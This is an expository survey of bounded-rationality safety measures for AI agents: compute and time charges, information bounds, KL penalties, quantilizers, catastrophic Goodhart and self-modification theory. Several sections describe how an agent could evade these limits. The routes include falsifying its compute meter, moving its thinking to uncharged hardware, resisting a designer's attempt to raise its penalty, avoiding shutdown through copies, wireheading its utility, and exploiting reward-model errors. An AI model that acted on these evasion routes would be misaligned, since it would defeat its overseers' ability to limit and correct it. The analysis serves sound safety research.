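Real agents usually have some idea of which plans look promising. The economist Martin Weitzman analysed this case in 1979 as the "Pandora's box" problem, in which each box has its own opening cost and known distribution of prizes. *Pandora's AI Model Routing Box* (2026) summarizes the solution. Each box has a reservation price, the value of b at which the box is only just worth opening. The agent opens boxes in descending order of reservation price, and stops when its best prize exceeds the highest reservation price of any unopened box.

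This order favours long shots. Suppose one kind of plan is equally likely to be worth any amount from 0 to 1, while another has a 1% chance of being worth 10 and is otherwise worth nothing. The first kind is worth five times as much on average. But at c = 0.02, its reservation price is 0.8, compared with 8 for the long shot, so the agent examines the long shot first. Charging for each plan shortens the search but also directs the agent towards plans with a small chance of an extreme payoff.

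Kinniment's agent can use only plans it has examined. In another version of Weitzman's problem, the agent may take a box unopened, so a high price can lead it to act without checking instead of doing nothing. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) uses a game in which one box holds a prize and each check multiplies the final reward by a factor γ. An agent should commit without checking once its confidence in one box exceeds γ. If γ is 0.9, an agent that is 95% sure should act on its guess. Even small language models could handle this game, but they struggled to weigh costs in two more realistic tasks.

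Software can apply the stopping rule on a language model's behalf. In *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025) treat each response as a box. The quality of the responses isn't known in advance, so their program makes an optimistic estimate of the threshold and stops once a response beats it. It matched the quality of a method that always generates a fixed number of responses, while generating 15–35% fewer on average. *Online Pandora's Box for Contextual LLM Cascading* (2026) extends the idea to choosing which of several models to query. A stopping rule can therefore lower effort without lowering quality when prices reflect real costs. Because the threshold estimate is optimistic, a program with less information about its options tends to search for longer.

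### Deciding how long to think

The stopping rule assumes that the agent knows its threshold without having to work it out. Reasoning about how much to reason, called metareasoning, also uses computation. Ortega and colleagues describe an agent that finds it too hard to maximize a utility U and might maximize U − C instead, where C is the cost of evaluating each policy. But U − C is just another function to maximize, U′, and evaluating it has its own cost, C′. Subtracting C′ creates a third problem, and so on without end. *Defeasible Decisions* (2013) calls this "Hamlet's problem" and escapes it by accepting a less than perfect decision at the top level.

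*Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* proves that even a single level of metareasoning is computationally hard in three simple versions of the problem. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, study how an agent should divide a limited budget between deciding how to solve a problem and solving it.

Russell and Wefald approximated the value of each computation by treating it as the last one the agent could do. This takes little computation, but it often stops the agent too early. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for choosing correctly between A and B, is 80% sure of A, and is charged 0.02 points for each test, which is right 75% of the time. One result in favour of B would still leave A more likely, so a single test can't change the agent's choice and appears worthless. Two results in favour of B would change it. An agent that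 looks two steps ahead can run one test, then a second only if the first favours B. Its accuracy rises from 80% to 86.25%, a gain of 0.0625 points for an average charge of 0.027, so the tests are worth running.

Hay and colleagues prove that whenever the short-sighted rule recommends another computation, so does the best possible policy. As the example shows, the best policy sometimes continues when the short-sighted rule would stop. Some of the restraint a designer sees at a given price may therefore come from crude metareasoning, and would disappear as the agent became better at judging when more computation is worthwhile.

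Ortega and colleagues avoid the regress by not assuming that the agent calculates its own costs. Their agent tries to maximize U until something interrupts it at a moment it can't predict, then uses the best answer it has. To an observer, it seems to be trading U against a cost. But the agent has no motive to think less and would use any extra time it got, so its thinking is limited by a cap rather than a price.

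### Paying for a program

Game theorists also stop the regress by having the agent choose a whole program once. In *Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014), each player picks a program and pays for the resources the program uses, which may include running time, memory or random numbers. In one version of the paper's prime-or-pass problem, a wrong answer costs $1,000 and a correct one earns $1 more than passing, so the player should pass once the number is so long that testing it would cost more than $1.

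The players in this model are charged for running a program but not for finding the best one. Halpern and Pass say this suits players with enough experience to know how the available programs behave. For a designer, the omission is a large gap, because running a program that prints a stored answer incurs almost no charge. If the number being tested is prime, the best program outputs "prime" without testing anything.

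Russell and Subramanian reach a similar arrangement through engineering. They define a bounded-optimal agent as one that runs the best program its hardware allows, and they leave the search for that program to the designer. The designer can search once, in advance, and the agent then uses the results in every later decision without being charged for the search.

What an agent is charged for can matter more than how much it is charged. Halpern and Pass consider two players who repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or cheat, in a game with a known number of rounds. In standard theory, both always cheat. If there is even a small charge for memory, both can do best by playing "tit for tat", which copies the other player's last move. A player could then gain only by cheating in the final round, which requires keeping count of the rounds. Cheating in that round would gain 2 points at that moment,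 but in a 100-round game where each round matters 10% less than the one before, a memory charge of about 0.00005 points is enough to deter it. A charge on running time too small to affect simple programs would leave the incentive to cheat in place.

Charging an agent for reading evidence can make its conclusions depend on the order in which the evidence arrives. Halpern and Pass describe two agents that start with slightly different beliefs and are given the same reports. The early reports favour one answer, and the later ones favour the other more strongly. The agent that already leaned towards the first answer becomes confident enough to stop reading, while the other reads on and reaches the opposite conclusion. If a designer relies on sending corrections to an agent charged in this way, the agent may have stopped reading before they arrive.

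### Charging for physical time

A designer can avoid counting computations by charging for time. The agent chooses a moment T, measured from when it starts, and maximizes

U(T) − λT,

where U(T) is the value of the state of the world at that moment. The agent chooses T because the designer doesn't know in advance when further work will stop being worthwhile.

If U always lies between Umin and Umax, the agent never chooses a T longer than (Umax − Umin)/λ. Stopping at once scores at least Umin, and working until T scores at most Umax − λT, so working past this limit would score less than stopping at once. With U between 0 and 1 and a price λ of 0.01 per hour, the limit is 100 hours. This limit exists only because U is bounded, since a large enough U could otherwise justify any delay.

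Measuring physical time has some advantages over counting operations. It includes the time an agent spends planning and acting, as well as the time a helper spends doing the work. Time is also a single quantity that doesn't depend on human values, whereas penalizing an agent's impact requires specifying which changes to the world matter. Time pressure might encourage honesty too, if deceiving the people who judge the result would take longer than doing the job.

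However, the agent still looks for the best combination of plan and finishing time. The formula penalizes a hard search only if the search takes longer, and parallel hardware can do an enormous search quickly. Suppose the designer charges the ticket agent 0.02 per second instead of 0.02 per plan, and the agent can examine 1,000 plans at once. After one second, its best plan is worth 0.999 on average, for a total charge of 0.02. Its chance of choosing one of the flawed one-in-a-million plans is about 1 in 1,000, or 200 times higher than with the per-plan charge. A designer who charges for time therefore also has to limit the agent's hardware.

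The formula also doesn't specify what happens after T. An agent that isn't sure whether T has passed has a reason to keep working in case it hasn't, however unlikely that becomes. The designer could add a reward for the agent being switched off at T, but "switched off" would have to cover any copies and successors, and nobody has an objective definition that does. The designer could instead ask whether a person who saw the state of the world at T would agree that the agent was off, but the penalty would then depend on human judgement again.

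### Charging for computation and energy

Penalizing an agent's use of computation or energy resembles regularization in machine learning. A system trained only to maximize its score on training examples may memorize them, so developers often penalize large weights, which pushes the system towards simpler patterns. An agent's goal, like a training score, is an imperfect stand-in for what the designer wants. A penalty on computation or energy could similarly discourage the agent from pursuing the last fraction of its score no matter how much of either it takes.

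Two arguments favour putting the charge in the agent's objective. First, the agent has less reason to resist a charge that is part of its own goal than a limit imposed from outside. Second, if the designer sets the charge too high, the agent does nothing, which is usually safe. The second argument fails if the agent can act on plans it hasn't examined, because a very high charge then makes it act without thinking.

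Both penalties also have loopholes. If the penalty counts a particular kind of arithmetic operation, the agent could move its thinking to hardware that doesn't use that operation. If the penalty counts energy, the agent could try to build a reversible computer, which in principle can compute with almost no energy. A discovery in physics could even make the designer's definition of energy or computation unclear.

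An agent could escape the charge by inventing new hardware, but it would first be charged for the large amount of thought and energy this takes. Suppose it is charged 1,000 points to develop hardware that then saves it 1 point a day. An agent that expects to run for ten years and cares equally about every day gains by building it. If the agent values each day 1% less than the day before, all its future savings are worth only 100 points, and it doesn't build the hardware. A small job gives similar protection, since an agent that expects to be charged 50 points in total can't save 1,000. Kinniment adds that an agent that accepts the first adequate plan may never find the loophole.

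All these charges make an agent less effective by design, so a developer in a close race with competitors would be tempted to leave them out.

### Simpler plans, giving up and switching off

A charge on all computation favours plans that are simple to find and carry out. One commenter on *Laziness in AI* imagines an agent that values smiles on human faces. The agent could speak kindly to people or wire up their facial muscles, and a charge on energy favours kind words because the wiring would take far more work. The commenter also suggests that people would find simple plans easier to understand and respond to.

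Kinniment points out that this makes the price harder to set. A price high enough to keep the search short may also rule out complicated plans that the job needs. The designer has to use one number to control both how hard the agent searches and what kind of plan it prefers.

The charge can also lead an agent to give up. Kinniment's example is an agent that works through increasingly difficult puzzles. Suppose each solved puzzle earns 1 point, and the computation for successive puzzles costs 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.6 points. The agent solves four and stops. It solves only two if the price triples, and doesn't start if the price rises elevenfold. An agent that can't tell how hard a job is until it has begun may abandon it halfway, which could be worse than never starting if the job is surgery or power grid repair.

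Once the penalty for further computation exceeds the reward it could bring, the agent does best to compute as little as possible, and Kinniment suggests that this could include turning itself off. That would be convenient for a designer, because most goals give an agent a reason to keep running. But the agent has a reason to switch off only if the penalty covers the computation it uses while idle. Otherwise, even a slight chance of being useful later is a reason to stay on.

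## Information bounds: what an agent can do with few bits

A designer who limits what an agent learns, or how far it departs from its habits, may hope that a little information can have only a little effect. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, Touchette and Lloyd proved a result about controllers that seems to support this hope. A controller is a device that acts on a system to bring it into a desired state, as a thermostat does with a room.

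### The Touchette–Lloyd bound

Touchette and Lloyd measure a controller's success by entropy, which is the uncertainty about a system's state in bits. A tossed coin that nobody has looked at has 1 bit of entropy, and a coin that certainly shows heads has none. An open-loop controller acts without looking at the system, like a lawn sprinkler on a timer. A closed-loop controller looks first, like a sprinkler with a moisture sensor. The bound is

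ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;A).

ΔH_closed is the entropy a closed-loop controller removes, and ΔH_open is the most any open-loop controller can remove with the same set of actions. I(X;A) is the mutual information between the system's initial state X and the controller's action A.

Suppose a switch is equally likely to be up or down, and a controller can either flip it or leave it alone. Without looking at the switch, the controller can't make its position more predictable, so ΔH_open is 0. If the controller looks first, it can flip the switch only when the switch is up, which always leaves the switch down. The controller has then gathered 1 bit of information and removed 1 bit of entropy. If its sensor is right only three times in four, the controller gathers 0.19 bits of information. The switch is then left down three times in four, which leaves 0.81 bits of entropy, so the controller has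 removed 0.19 bits.

Grouping cases by the action the controller chooses shows why the bound holds. Within each group, the controller always does the same thing, so it can't remove more entropy than an open-loop controller starting from the same group. Its only advantage comes from sorting the cases into groups, which reduces uncertainty by exactly the mutual information.

The bound is weaker than it looks. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, define ΔH_open as the best result a blind controller could achieve across all starting distributions, rather than from the actual one. *Proof Explained*, a forum tutorial on the theorem, illustrates the difference with a game in which the controller has to name a string of five binary digits. A right answer resets the string to 00000, and a wrong one replaces it with a random string other than 00000.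 Suppose only two strings are possible, with equal probability. A blind guess raises the entropy from 1 bit to about 3.5, while a controller that learns which string it is can bring the entropy to zero, so one bit of information improves the result by about 3.5 bits.

An agent with a small information budget can still have a very large effect wherever the world contains locks, such as passwords. Suppose a 50-bit password protects a memory that holds a million bits. An agent that guesses the password has one chance in 2⁵⁰ of being right, so on average it controls about a billionth of a bit of the memory, while an agent that knows the password controls all million bits. The Touchette–Lloyd bound allows this because ΔH_open covers the case where the password is certain and even a blind controller can overwrite the whole memory.

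The bound is more useful for systems that keep becoming unpredictable. If the uncertainty about a system doubles at every step, a controller needs at least 1 new bit per step to hold it in place. Touchette and Lloyd simulated a controller for the logistic map, a simple equation whose values vary chaotically. The controller held the value near an unstable point for 100 steps, and the chaos returned as soon as the control stopped. A cap on information per step could therefore prevent an agent from steering a chaotic system for long.

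An observer can also use the bound to detect information that a cost measure has missed. If an agent removes more entropy than any blind controller could, it must have learned something about the system. But this test can miss most of what the agent knows. In another example from *Proof Explained*, a controller removes 2.17 bits of entropy where a blind one could remove at most 1. The bound implies that the controller used at least 1.17 bits of information, but it actually used 4.

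### Entropy removed is not harm done

Entropy measures how predictable the final state is, whether that state is good or bad. Suppose an agent can either open a floodgate above a town or keep it shut. Choosing between the two takes at most one bit, but the damage depends on how much water is behind the gate.

Some destructive acts need no information at all. If the switch's controller had a third action, "set to down", it could remove the full bit of entropy without checking the switch's position. Similarly, a fire destroys a library whatever is in the books. Limiting what an agent knows restrains it least when it uses crude methods that work in any situation.

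Touchette and Lloyd acknowledge that controlling a system takes more than limiting its entropy. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the analysis to a wider class of cost functions. A designer could in principle use such a result to bound harm directly, but would first have to define a function that measures harm. A designer who could do that reliably would have less need to limit the agent's information.

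### Charging for departures from a default

Another approach is to charge an agent for behaving unusually. Ortega and Braun (2011), in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, describe an agent that starts with a default policy π₀, which gives the probability of each action before the agent deliberates. It then chooses a new policy π to maximize

E[R] − λ KL(π‖π₀),

where E[R] is the expected reward under π, and KL(π‖π₀) is the KL divergence of the new policy from the default. If λ is a price per bit, the best policy is

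π(a) ∝ π₀(a) 2^{R(a)/λ}.

This is Matějka and McKay's choice rule with a default that the designer fixes in advance. *Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2016) also gives a version that caps the KL divergence instead of penalizing it.

*An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2014) presents planning as the process that turns the default policy into the new one. Ortega and colleagues describe how an agent can follow the new policy without evaluating every option. It draws options at random from the default policy and accepts each with a probability that rises with its reward.

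This charge applies only to changes in behaviour, so, like a charge for information, it doesn't cover computation. A chess program isn't charged for playing grandmaster moves if they are its default, or for thinking for a week and then deciding to do what it would have done anyway. Ortega and Braun left the relation between their charge and the use of computing resources, such as time and memory, for future work.

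A large enough reward also overcomes this penalty. Suppose an action has a default probability of 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion, and every other action earns nothing. With a penalty of 1 point per bit, the agent takes this action about 0.1% of the time if it earns 30 points, half the time if it earns 40, and 99.9% of the time if it earns 50.

### Ten bits on average, or ten bits at most

A cap on the average KL divergence holds however large the reward is, but it permits more than its size suggests. Suppose a designer allows an agent 10 bits, and the agent wants to bring about an event that has a probability of 2⁻⁴⁰ by default. The cheapest way to do this is to raise the event's probability to p and otherwise behave as usual. The largest p that the agent can afford satisfies

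p log₂(p/2⁻⁴⁰) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − 2⁻⁴⁰)) = 10,

which gives p ≈ 0.27. With a budget of only 10 bits, the agent can turn a one-in-a-trillion event into one that happens more than a quarter of the time.

This is possible because KL divergence is an average. The event is about 300 billion (2³⁸) times more likely than under the default, so it contributes 38 bits when it happens, but it happens only 27% of the time. The rest of the time, the agent does what it would have done anyway and uses almost none of its budget.

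A designer can instead limit how much the agent raises the probability of any single action. If no action may become more than 2¹⁰ times likelier than under the default, the same event has a probability of at most 2⁻³⁰, about one in a billion.

A quantilizer satisfies a limit of this kind. Its designer chooses a fraction q and a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction q, keeping the relative probabilities of the base distribution. Each action is therefore at most 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. With q = 2⁻¹⁰, the quantilizer picks from roughly the top thousandth.

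Such a quantilizer also departs from its base distribution by 10 bits on average, but it spreads those bits evenly, making every action it might take exactly 1,024 times likelier. The agent with the average cap can instead use nearly all its bits to make one event likelier.

### What a quantilizer guarantees

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI alignment nonprofit. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a quantilizer that picks from the top 10% of actions has an expected cost at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and one that picks from the top 1% has at most 100 times that cost. The cost can be any harm that the score leaves out, as long as it is never negative. The designer doesn't have to know which actions are harmful, because picking from the top fraction q makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was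 under the base distribution.

Taylor also showed that no other strategy with the same guarantee scores higher on average. If the designer can't say which actions are harmful, the guarantee has to hold even if all the harm comes from a single action. The strategy therefore can't choose any action with more than 1/q times its base probability, and it does best by raising the probabilities of the highest-scoring actions to that limit.

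The guarantee depends on the base distribution. If ordinary actions cause a disaster one time in a thousand, a quantilizer that picks from the top thousandth could cause one every time. And if ordinary actions do great harm and equally great good, so that the two cancel out on average, the quantilizer might multiply the harm without multiplying the good.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares q, the top fraction of actions a quantilizer picks from, to a knob that seems to improve performance as the designer turns it down, while the risk grows until the agent fails, perhaps suddenly. A designer who judges only by the scores has no reason to stop. Suppose the highest-scoring millionth of actions are all disastrous. The chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000 when the quantilizer picks from the top 1%, 1 in 100 when it picks from the top 0.01%, and 100% when it picks from the top millionth.

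Repeated decisions can also defeat the limit. Suppose a trading agent either buys or sells one share every minute, and each choice has a default probability of 1/2. A quantilizer that picks from the top half of its options can choose freely every time, because it can double either option's probability from 1/2 to 1. Over 40 minutes it can produce any sequence of trades, even though each sequence has a default probability of only 2⁻⁴⁰. If another computer recorded the trades as ones and zeros and ran them as a program, the agent could write that program one trade at a time.

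The limit therefore has to cover the agent's whole sequence of actions. That makes it very tight, because a limit of 2¹⁰ lets the agent settle only ten such choices with certainty. The limit also applies to good outcomes, so if a successful cancer treatment has a default probability of 2⁻⁴⁰, the quantilizer finds it with probability at most 2⁻³⁰. Arbital raises the same concern about the long run, saying that a quantilizer will probably fail to reach a good future if that future is very unlikely by default.

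### When reward errors have heavy tails

The weakness of an average limit matters most when the reward is an imperfect measure of what the designer wants, as it usually is in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers train a reward model to predict which responses people prefer, then train a language model to score well on it. They also subtract a KL penalty from the score, which keeps the language model close to its original behaviour, where the reward model is more reliable.

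*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies when such a penalty works. It writes the measured reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of a response and X is the reward model's error. The results depend on how quickly extreme rewards become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t, and light-tailed otherwise.

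Suppose the original model's rewards are heavy-tailed with a finite average. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any target reward and any KL budget, however small, some policy reaches the target within the budget. It does so by making extreme rewards slightly more common. For example, if the original model earns a reward above x with probability x⁻², for x of at least 1, then rewards above 1,000 occur once in a million responses. Raising their frequency to 1% adds about 20 points to the average reward and uses 0.12 bits. Raising the frequency of rewards above a million from one in a trillion to one in 100,000 also adds about 20 points but uses only 0.0002 bits.

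No finite penalty on KL divergence can restrain an agent that faces these rewards. With the same distribution, the ticket-buying agent from search theory would have a definite stopping point, because it is charged for every plan it examines. A quantilizer's gain is also limited. If it picks from the top 1/1,024 of responses, its average reward is 64.

If the heavy tail comes from the error X and the true value V is light-tailed, almost all the extra reward is worthless, because a policy that stays very close to the original model can't change the average of V by much, even as U grows without limit. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

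Raising the average reward takes many more bits when the tails are lighter. If the original model's rewards follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, adding 20 points to the average takes at least 24 bits. If they follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, it takes about 289. Kwa and colleagues prove that if V and X are independent and both light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then lowering the penalty on KL divergence raises the true value without limit.

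This last result depends heavily on independence, which often fails in practice. Suppose the reward model makes large errors on mediocre responses and none on very good or very bad ones. The highest scores then go to mediocre responses that the model has overrated, so selecting for a high score doesn't find good ones, even though all the tails are light.

Selecting by threshold has a related problem. Kwa and colleagues consider an agent that picks at random among options scoring above some level. If the errors are independent of V and have sufficiently heavier tails, raising that level eventually gives options that are no better than the default on average. Quantilizers select this way, so making q very small can add risk while adding almost no value, even though the limit on expected cost still holds.

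Kwa and colleagues also tested two openly available reward models. They scored 30,000 random strings of text with each model, and 16,000 texts written by a chat model with one of the two. Most of the results looked light-tailed, though one set was ambiguous. They then ran an automated search for text that the larger reward model would overrate. Replacing 1% of responses with the best text they found would take about 19 bits and raise the average reward by only about 0.02 points, so the catastrophic policy wasn't available there. However, the search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible texts, and future reward models may behave differently.

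The theorem shows that bad policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely increase both the reward and the KL divergence, which could still produce real value. Limiting the reward, which also shortened the search for plans, would rule out the catastrophic case, but it can distort the goal. For instance, a stock-trading agent whose rewards are capped in both directions has no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

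### Short outputs

Quantilizers may be more similar than they seem to an older idea, limiting how much an AI can output. An optimizer that always finds the best output of at most n bits performs about as well as a quantilizer that picks from the top 2⁻ⁿ fraction of strategies. This match holds only up to a fixed number of extra bits, and it assumes that a short output can describe a program that carries out a longer strategy.

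An example with n = 10 shows why the optimizer can match the quantilizer. A short program can generate a long list of strategies that is, for practical purposes, a random sample from the base distribution. Thirteen bits are enough to number the first 8,192 strategies on the list. On average, eight of these are in the top 1/1,024 of the base distribution, and the chance that none are is about 1 in 3,000. The optimizer can therefore output the program and the number of a good strategy. This takes 13 bits plus the length of the program, which doesn't grow with n.

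The quantilizer can match the optimizer if its base distribution favours short descriptions. If each extra bit in a strategy's description halves its base probability, the best strategy with a 10-bit description has a base probability of about 2⁻¹⁰. A quantilizer that picks from a top fraction slightly smaller than 2⁻¹⁰ will do at least as well as that strategy.

Critics of quantilizers take this as a reason to reject them, since alignment researchers had already judged restrictions on an AI's inputs and outputs inadequate. The argument is strongest when the base distribution favours short descriptions, because a drastic plan can be as short as "Copy yourself to every computer". It is weaker when the base distribution comes from what people do, since people may almost never carry out a drastic plan, even if it is easy to describe. A quantilizer would then rarely choose that plan, while an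 optimizer limited to short outputs could choose it every time.

The comparison also leaves out computation. Limiting the length of the answer doesn't limit how much thinking goes into choosing it. The optimizer may have to evaluate thousands of strategies to find its 13-bit number, and trillions at n = 40.

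## Self-modification theory: whether the agent keeps the price

An agent that can edit its own program could set λ to zero to avoid the charge for thinking. In 2008 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that intelligent systems in general will try to preserve their goals, since a goal is more likely to be achieved if the system's future versions keep pursuing it. Similarly, a person who cares about their savings wouldn't take a pill that made them stop caring about money, because they would then spend the savings. If the charge is part of the agent's goal, Omohundro's argument implies that the agent will try to keep it.

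At a price of 0.02 per plan, the ticket-buying agent from search theory accepts any plan worth more than 0.8 and scores 0.8 on average after the charge. If it cut its price to 0.005, its future self would hold out for a plan worth more than 0.9 and examine ten plans on average. The agent judges that future at its current price, so it expects 0.95 − 0.2 = 0.75, which is worse than leaving the price alone. Raising the price to 0.08 would also net 0.75, because the future self would stop too early. Setting the price to zero would be far worse than either change, because the future self would never have a reason to stop searching.

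### Which agents preserve their goals

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) turned Omohundro's argument into a theorem. At each step, the agent in the paper's model chooses an action and the policy it will follow at the next step. In a second version, it chooses its next utility function, the rule that scores outcomes. The agent can make any such change at any time. That overstates what a real agent could do, but it means a guarantee for this agent also covers agents less able to modify themselves.

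Whether an agent keeps a penalty on its own thinking depends on how it evaluates futures in which it has changed. A "hedonistic" agent scores each future moment with the utility function it will have at that moment, so it does best by adopting one that gives every outcome the maximum score. Everitt and colleagues imagine a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface and types a command that fixes its utility at 1. It then has no reason to play well, only to stop people from undoing the change. A hedonistic agent with a thinking penalty would discard both the penalty and its task.

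An "ignorant" agent uses its current utility function but predicts the future as if its policy could never change. Every self-modification then looks equally good to it, so it might accidentally delete the charge for thinking while tidying its code.

A "realistic" agent judges outcomes by its current utility function and predicts how its altered self would behave. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts is just as good by the original utility function, at least in the situations that its choices lead to. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had already argued that agents won't choose to change their utility functions, under some usual assumptions. Everitt and colleagues' theorem covers every optimal policy of a realistic agent, whereas Hibbard's result, according to them, shows only that some optimal policy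 involves no self-modification, which is true even of ignorant agents.

The theorem protects the utility function but not the evidence that feeds into it. The realistic chess agent won't rewrite its goal, but it might still tamper with the chess program so that the program reports wins. Similarly, an agent could leave λ unchanged and falsify the meter that reports C, if its objective refers to the meter reading and not to the computation itself. It would also preserve any gaps in the cost measure, because it wants to keep the charge as written.

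Stability can also work against the designer. If the designer decides that 0.02 was too low and wants to raise the price to 0.08, the ticket agent stands to lose 0.05 points per search, so it has a reason to resist. Everitt and colleagues list this resistance among the unsolved problems of realistic agents. It matters a good deal here because the price needs to rise whenever the stakes do. The designer could start with an objective that includes a schedule for raising λ as rewards rise, and the agent would then want to keep the schedule. Replacing the objective from time to time wouldn't work as well, since the agent would have a reason to freeze the current version first.

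### Cheaper thinking at the same price

An agent can keep its price and still think much harder than before, because the price applies to each unit of computation and a better program gets more thinking out of each unit. Suppose the price is 0.00002 points per operation and the ticket agent needs 1,000 operations to examine a plan. It then rewrites itself so that it needs only 10.

| | Before the rewrite | After the rewrite |
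|---|---|---|
| Price per operation | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |
| Charge per plan | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| Stops at a plan worth more than | 0.8 | 0.98 |
| Plans examined, on average | 5 | 50 |
| Operations used, on average | 5,000 | 500 |
| Average value of the chosen plan | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| Average score after the charge | 0.8 | 0.98 |

The agent approves of this rewrite under its current goal because the rewrite raises its score. A designer watching the meter would see computation fall by 90%, even though the agent now examines ten times as many plans and is ten times as likely to pick one of the flawed plans that occur once in a million. Its capability rises even more than its search does, since 5,000 operations once let it examine 5 plans and would now let it examine 500.

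Everitt and colleagues count it as an advantage of their approach that the utility function doesn't have to punish rewrites of this kind, which "might improve computation time while encouraging essentially identical behaviour". Under a thinking penalty, though, the behaviour doesn't stay identical, because the agent stops thinking at a different point when thinking is penalised less.

The agent's incentive to improve itself depends on the payoffs. In the example, the rewrite adds 0.18 points per search, but another hundredfold improvement would add less than 0.02 because the score can't exceed 1. The incentive therefore shrinks with each improvement. With the Pareto payoffs from search theory, it grows instead, because the agent's average score after the charge is 4/c², where c is the charge per plan. Each halving of c quadruples the score. Starting from c = 0.02, the first halving adds 30,000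 points and the second adds 120,000. Limiting the payoffs therefore weakens the incentive for self-improvement as well as shortening the search.

Faster code lowers the charge for thinking if the designer charges for operations, seconds or joules, but not if the designer charges for each plan the agent examines. Charging per plan would stop the agent from lowering its charge this way, but only if the designer could still recognize a plan inside a program that the agent has rewritten.

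A cap on operations does worse here than a price. Suppose the designer had limited the agent to 5,000 operations per search and charged nothing. Before the rewrite, the agent could examine 5 plans. Afterwards it could examine 500, and it would, because operations below the cap carry no charge. The rewrite therefore multiplies the search by 100 under the cap, compared with 10 under the price.

### Agents that optimize imperfectly

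The theorem of Everitt and colleagues assumes an agent that always picks the best available option. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) studied what happens when the agent's choices fall slightly short of the best. Their agent earns between 0 and 1 at each step and discounts the future by a factor γ, so a reward one step later counts γ times as much. With γ = 0.9, earning 1 at every step forever is worth 10.

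They consider four kinds of imperfection. An imperfect optimizer may choose options whose expected total value is up to ε below the best. A misaligned agent's utility function is wrong by up to ε at each step. An ignorant agent's probability for any event it might observe next is off by up to ε (Everitt and colleagues use "ignorant" differently). An impatient agent discounts the future more steeply than it should.

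The loss in each case is the value the agent could still obtain from step t onwards, minus the value it is on course to obtain. Tětek and colleagues do not discount this loss for the steps before t.

| Imperfection | Largest possible loss at step t | With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Imperfect optimization | min(ε/γ^{t−1}, 1/(1−γ)) | 0.01 at step 1, rising to all 10 points at step 67 |
| Wrong utility function | 2ε/(1−γ) | 0.2 of 10 points, at every step |
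| Wrong beliefs | 2/(1−γ) − 2/(1−γ(1−ε)) | 1.65 of 10 points, at every step |
| Impatience | about (2γ*^k − 1)/(1−γ*), where k = 1/log₂(1/γ) | 87 of 100 points at every step, if the correct factor γ* is 0.99 |

For imperfect optimizers, the possible loss grows over time because of discounting. A loss of δ points at step t counts as only γ^{t−1}δ points at step 1. The agent's choices at step 1 are within ε of the best, so δ can be at most ε/γ^{t−1}. This bound is 0.07 points at step 20, 0.6 at step 40, and 5 at step 60. At step 67 it reaches 10, which is all the agent could have earned.

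Tětek and colleagues also describe an agent that adopts a new policy at every step and does nearly as badly as the bound allows. With these numbers, the first 66 policies choose the good action, and every later one chooses an action that earns nothing. Valued from step 1, these later failures lose less than 0.01 points, so the agent still counts as a nearly perfect optimizer. An agent that can't rewrite itself and stays within ε of the best at every step never loses more than ε.

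Making the agent more accurate only slightly delays the point where the bound reaches total loss. Cutting ε from 0.01 to 0.001 moves that point from step 67 to step 89. Making the agent more patient helps much more. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound reaches total loss at step 918.

The bound also applies to the average loss, and the loss in a particular case can come much sooner. The agent could rewrite itself at step 1 so that it fails completely after one rare observation. If that observation has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the agent loses 9 points when it occurs but only 0.009 on average, which is within ε.

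The other three imperfections behave differently because the agent optimizes perfectly by its own standards. A misaligned agent pursues a slightly wrong goal, but it never chooses a rewrite that it judges worse for that goal, so the original error persists without growing. The loss can still be large. An agent with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 prefers full reward for the next seven steps to full reward for all time after that. If the correct factor is 0.99, that choice gives up most of the available value.

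### How well the bound fits a thinking penalty

A thinking penalty is meant to make an agent optimize its task imperfectly. If the ticket agent runs one search per step, it falls about 0.1 points short of the best plan each time, which adds up to 1 point when γ is 0.9. With ε = 1, the bound reaches total loss at step 23. However, this ε measures only the shortfall in task reward R, while the agent evaluates its rewrites by R − λC. If it maximizes R − λC perfectly, its ε is zero by that measure, and the bound allows no deterioration.

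The agent is unlikely to maximize R − λC perfectly, partly because checking a proposed rewrite also takes computation. A high price therefore discourages careful checking, and an unchecked rewrite might change λ. Discounting could also lead the agent to remove the price. If no step can lose more than 1 point, deleting the charge from step 67 onwards loses less than 0.01 points when discounted to step 1, and an agent with ε = 0.01 could overlook a loss that small.

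Neither theorem strictly applies to an agent with a compute price. Both papers assume "modification-independence", which means that the utility function doesn't depend on how the agent has modified itself. Two programs that choose the same actions must therefore earn the same utility, even if one uses 1,000 operations and the other uses 10. A compute price would give them different utilities. Showing the agent a meter reading of its compute use doesn't solve this, because the models also assume that the agent's observations don't depend on its self-modifications.

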